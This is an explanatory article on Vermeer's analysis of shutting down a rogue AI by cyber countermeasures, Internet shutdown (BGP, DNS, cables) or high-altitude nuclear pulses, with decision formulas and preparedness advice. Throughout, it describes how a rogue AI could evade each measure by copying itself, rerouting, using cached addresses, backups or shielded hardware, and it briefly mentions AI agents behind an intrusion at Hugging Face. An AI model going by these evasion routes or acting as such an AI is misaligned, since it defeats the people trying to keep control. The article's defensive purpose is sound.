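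Vermeer considers only measures with global reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice. He therefore leaves out local power cuts, although he thinks they would probably be better wherever people could identify the target. He also leaves out microwave weapons and airstrikes on power stations, because they would be hard to use globally.

The least destructive of his three options is to use other software against the AI. One version, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from computer to computer and use up processing power so that the AI had less. The other, "hunter/killer AI", would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

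Both would have to break into computers, which Vermeer considers realistic if somebody has already built a rogue AI that can do the same. It is less clear that they would defeat the AI. Digital vermin would have to keep changing to evade its defences. A built-in off switch would let people remove the vermin afterwards, but the AI might find the switch and use it first.

A more basic problem with hunter/killer AI is that it may need a lot of independence to beat the rogue AI, and more independence would make it harder for people to control. But its owners could give it entire data centres, while the rogue AI might have to run on whatever computers it could break into. Vermeer thinks this kind of software is more likely to work than his other two options, but he stresses that it is highly speculative.

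These programs would also need the computers and networks that the other options would disable. If people shut down the Internet first, hunter/killer AI could not follow the rogue AI from one country to another. Vermeer suggests using software first, then restricting the Internet to stop any surviving copies from spreading or coordinating.

### Shutting down the Internet

Vermeer examines three ways of shutting down the Internet. The first uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to share which addresses they can reach. If the largest network companies all withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole Internet would become unreachable. The second uses the domain name system (DNS), which failed in part of AWS in October 2025. The third disconnects undersea cables and the exchange points where networks meet.

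| Method | Whose cooperation it needs | How an AI might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw BGP routes | Nearly all of the largest network companies, most of them probably outside the United States | Set up routes through smaller networks |
| Shut down DNS | 12 organisations that run the 13 root servers, nine of them based in the United States | Use stored numerical addresses |
| Disconnect exchanges and cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Use satellites and companies' private links |

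DNS looks the easiest to shut down, because the three operators outside the United States are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. It would not fail at once, since many computers keep copies of recent addresses, but most lookups would probably fail after a day. However, Vermeer points out that people need DNS because they can't remember long numbers, whereas an AI can. Shutting it down might therefore cut people off from their banks and hospitals while barely slowing the AI.

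Physical disconnection would be harder to evade, but Vermeer thinks complete disconnection is impossible on any useful timescale. There are more than 1,000 internet exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. But traffic is highly concentrated, and he thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most of it. This would make it harder for a rogue AI to move large amounts of data between continents. Its copies might still be able to coordinate over the remaining connections, because sending a short instruction takes far less capacity than sending a copy of the AI.

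An Internet shutdown could contain the AI but would not remove it. People would still have to find and delete each copy, and organise this without the Internet. Many of the engineers and repair crews described earlier rely on the Internet for their work. The shutdown would also disrupt payments, traffic control and some control systems for power and water.

### Nuclear explosions high above the Earth

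A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse, which causes sudden high voltages in wires on the ground. Vermeer concentrates on the fastest part of the pulse because it does the most harm to electronics. This part peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, so a wire one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, which could destroy some small components. Longer wires would pick up more. Beyond a certain size, a bigger bomb would not make the pulse much stronger.

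One explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area would get less than half of the peak strength. Only about 100,000 square kilometres would get more than three-quarters of it. The number of explosions N needed to cover an area A with a strong pulse is therefore roughly

N = A / 100,000 km².

The contiguous United States has about eight million square kilometres of land, so covering it would take around 80 explosions at 100,000 square kilometres each. Vermeer gives a range of 50 to 100. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, and covering a tenth of it would take 150 explosions if the strongly affected areas fit together without gaps or overlaps. Circular areas would have to overlap, which would raise the number to about 180. Covering all the world's land would then take about 1,800.

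The explosions could not all happen at once, because the ionised atmosphere needs time to return to normal between them, and nobody knows how much. An AI outside the area hit by the first explosion could use the interval to copy itself elsewhere or to switch off spare machines, which might protect them because the damage depends partly on whether a device is on.

Vermeer argues that this could be a viable option only if four things were true:

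1. The pulses would do enough damage to the equipment the AI needs.
2. The United States would have enough suitable weapons and could deliver them.
3. The attack would hurt the AI's ability to achieve its goals more than it hurt people's efforts to survive.
4. Other nuclear powers would not strike back.

He finds it extremely unlikely that all four would hold, especially if the attack had to be global. The first is impossible to check without setting off a real pulse. The fourth is doubtful because other governments would see what looked like the start of a nuclear war. Even if they had agreed to the plan, the third might still fail.

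### When a shutdown hurts people more than the AI

The third condition applies to every shutdown, not only to nuclear ones. A simple ratio shows what it requires. Let H be people's ability to respond and A the AI's ability to harm them. If a shutdown removes a share y of H and a share x of A, the ratio H/A changes by a factor of

(1 − y) / (1 − x).

People gain an advantage only if x, the share of the AI's capacity that is disabled, is greater than y, the share of people's. If an attack disabled 60% of the AI's capacity and 80% of people's, people's capacity relative to the AI's would be multiplied by 0.2/0.4, or one half, leaving them in a weaker position against what remained of the AI.

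A nuclear pulse could easily damage the power grid but leave many computers intact, because buildings protect the computers inside them. According to Vermeer, a building with metal siding and no windows would reduce the field about tenfold. A one-centimetre wire inside would then pick up 50 volts instead of 500, which many devices might survive. Concrete and masonry give less protection, but still a significant amount. Vermeer notes that the ordinary construction of large computing facilities may shield them particularly well. Power lines pick up far more voltage because they are outdoors and can be many kilometres long.

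The pulse might therefore wreck the grid and leave the data centres intact. As in the Texas outage of 2021, data centres could run on diesel while people went without heating and medical equipment. But this outage would cover a much larger area than that one, and damaged equipment would keep neighbouring grids from helping. An AI that relied on diesel would probably stop within days unless someone delivered more, but one with shielded solar equipment and batteries might keep running.

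Backups could also reverse an attack's early success. If an attack disabled 90% of the AI's capacity and 80% of people's, the factor would be 0.2/0.1, so people's relative position would be twice as good as before. But if the AI then used backups to recover to 30% of its original capacity while people were still at 20%, the factor would fall to about 0.67, leaving people in a worse relative position than before the attack. The result depends on who can repair faster. Backups can restore lost software quickly, but the AI would need to replace any chips the attack had destroyed.

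Vermeer also warns that the AI might control shielded robots. People would then lack the computers, phones and electricity they needed to fight machines that still worked.

The ratio leaves out some reasons for a shutdown. If the AI needed a certain amount of computing to carry out an attack, a shutdown that pushed it below that level could be worthwhile even if people lost more. This might justify desperate measures against an AI that was about to kill everyone. But officials would have to know how much computing the AI needed and where that computing was, and if they knew the location, they could probably cut its power directly.

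Disconnecting one data centre meets the condition much more easily, because the AI loses everything it has at that site and people lose only what they ran there. If the site's power were cut and its generators were off, x could be close to 1 for an AI that had not spread beyond it, and y could be close to zero if no essential service depended on the building.

### Acting before the AI spreads

This advantage disappears quickly as an AI makes copies. Suppose it runs at n sites, and officials have a 95% chance of finding and disconnecting each one. If these chances are independent, the chance of disconnecting all of them is 0.95ⁿ. That is 95% for one site, about 60% for ten and about 8% for fifty. A surviving copy could spread again if it found other computers to run on.

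The search may also start late. OpenAI took four days to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents, and an AI that was trying to hide might go undetected for much longer.

Officials would therefore often have to act on a suspicion. Let p be the chance that the AI really is rogue, K the cost of disconnecting a harmless one, and L the harm that a rogue one would do if they left it running. If disconnecting would work and waiting would not, they should disconnect when pL is greater than (1 − p)K, or

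p > K / (K + L).

If L is 1,000 times K, officials should act on a probability of only 0.1%. If hospitals depended on the site and K were 50 times larger, the threshold would rise to about 5%. Keeping essential services elsewhere, or giving them a fallback, would let officials act on weaker evidence.

The formula is too simple because it leaves out how false alarms affect compliance with later orders. If officials always acted at a probability of 0.1%, about 999 of every 1,000 disconnections would be false alarms. Companies would soon challenge the orders, and staff might stop taking them seriously. A short delay to gather evidence would then be worth some risk, particularly if officials could first block the site's network connection and leave its power on.

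Preparation could shorten that delay. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) treats loss of control as something to plan for like other emergencies. Vermeer also wants countries to coordinate before a crisis, because that would allow fast local and regional action instead of a global measure by one country. Officials could agree in advance who gives the order, what evidence they need and who turns off the generators.

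They could also practise cutting the power. The breaker at the Texas wind farm, for example, exists to protect the grid, but opening it in a drill would show whether the computers stopped or kept running on backup power. If the operator switched off the backup too, the drill would show which outside services had come to depend on the site.
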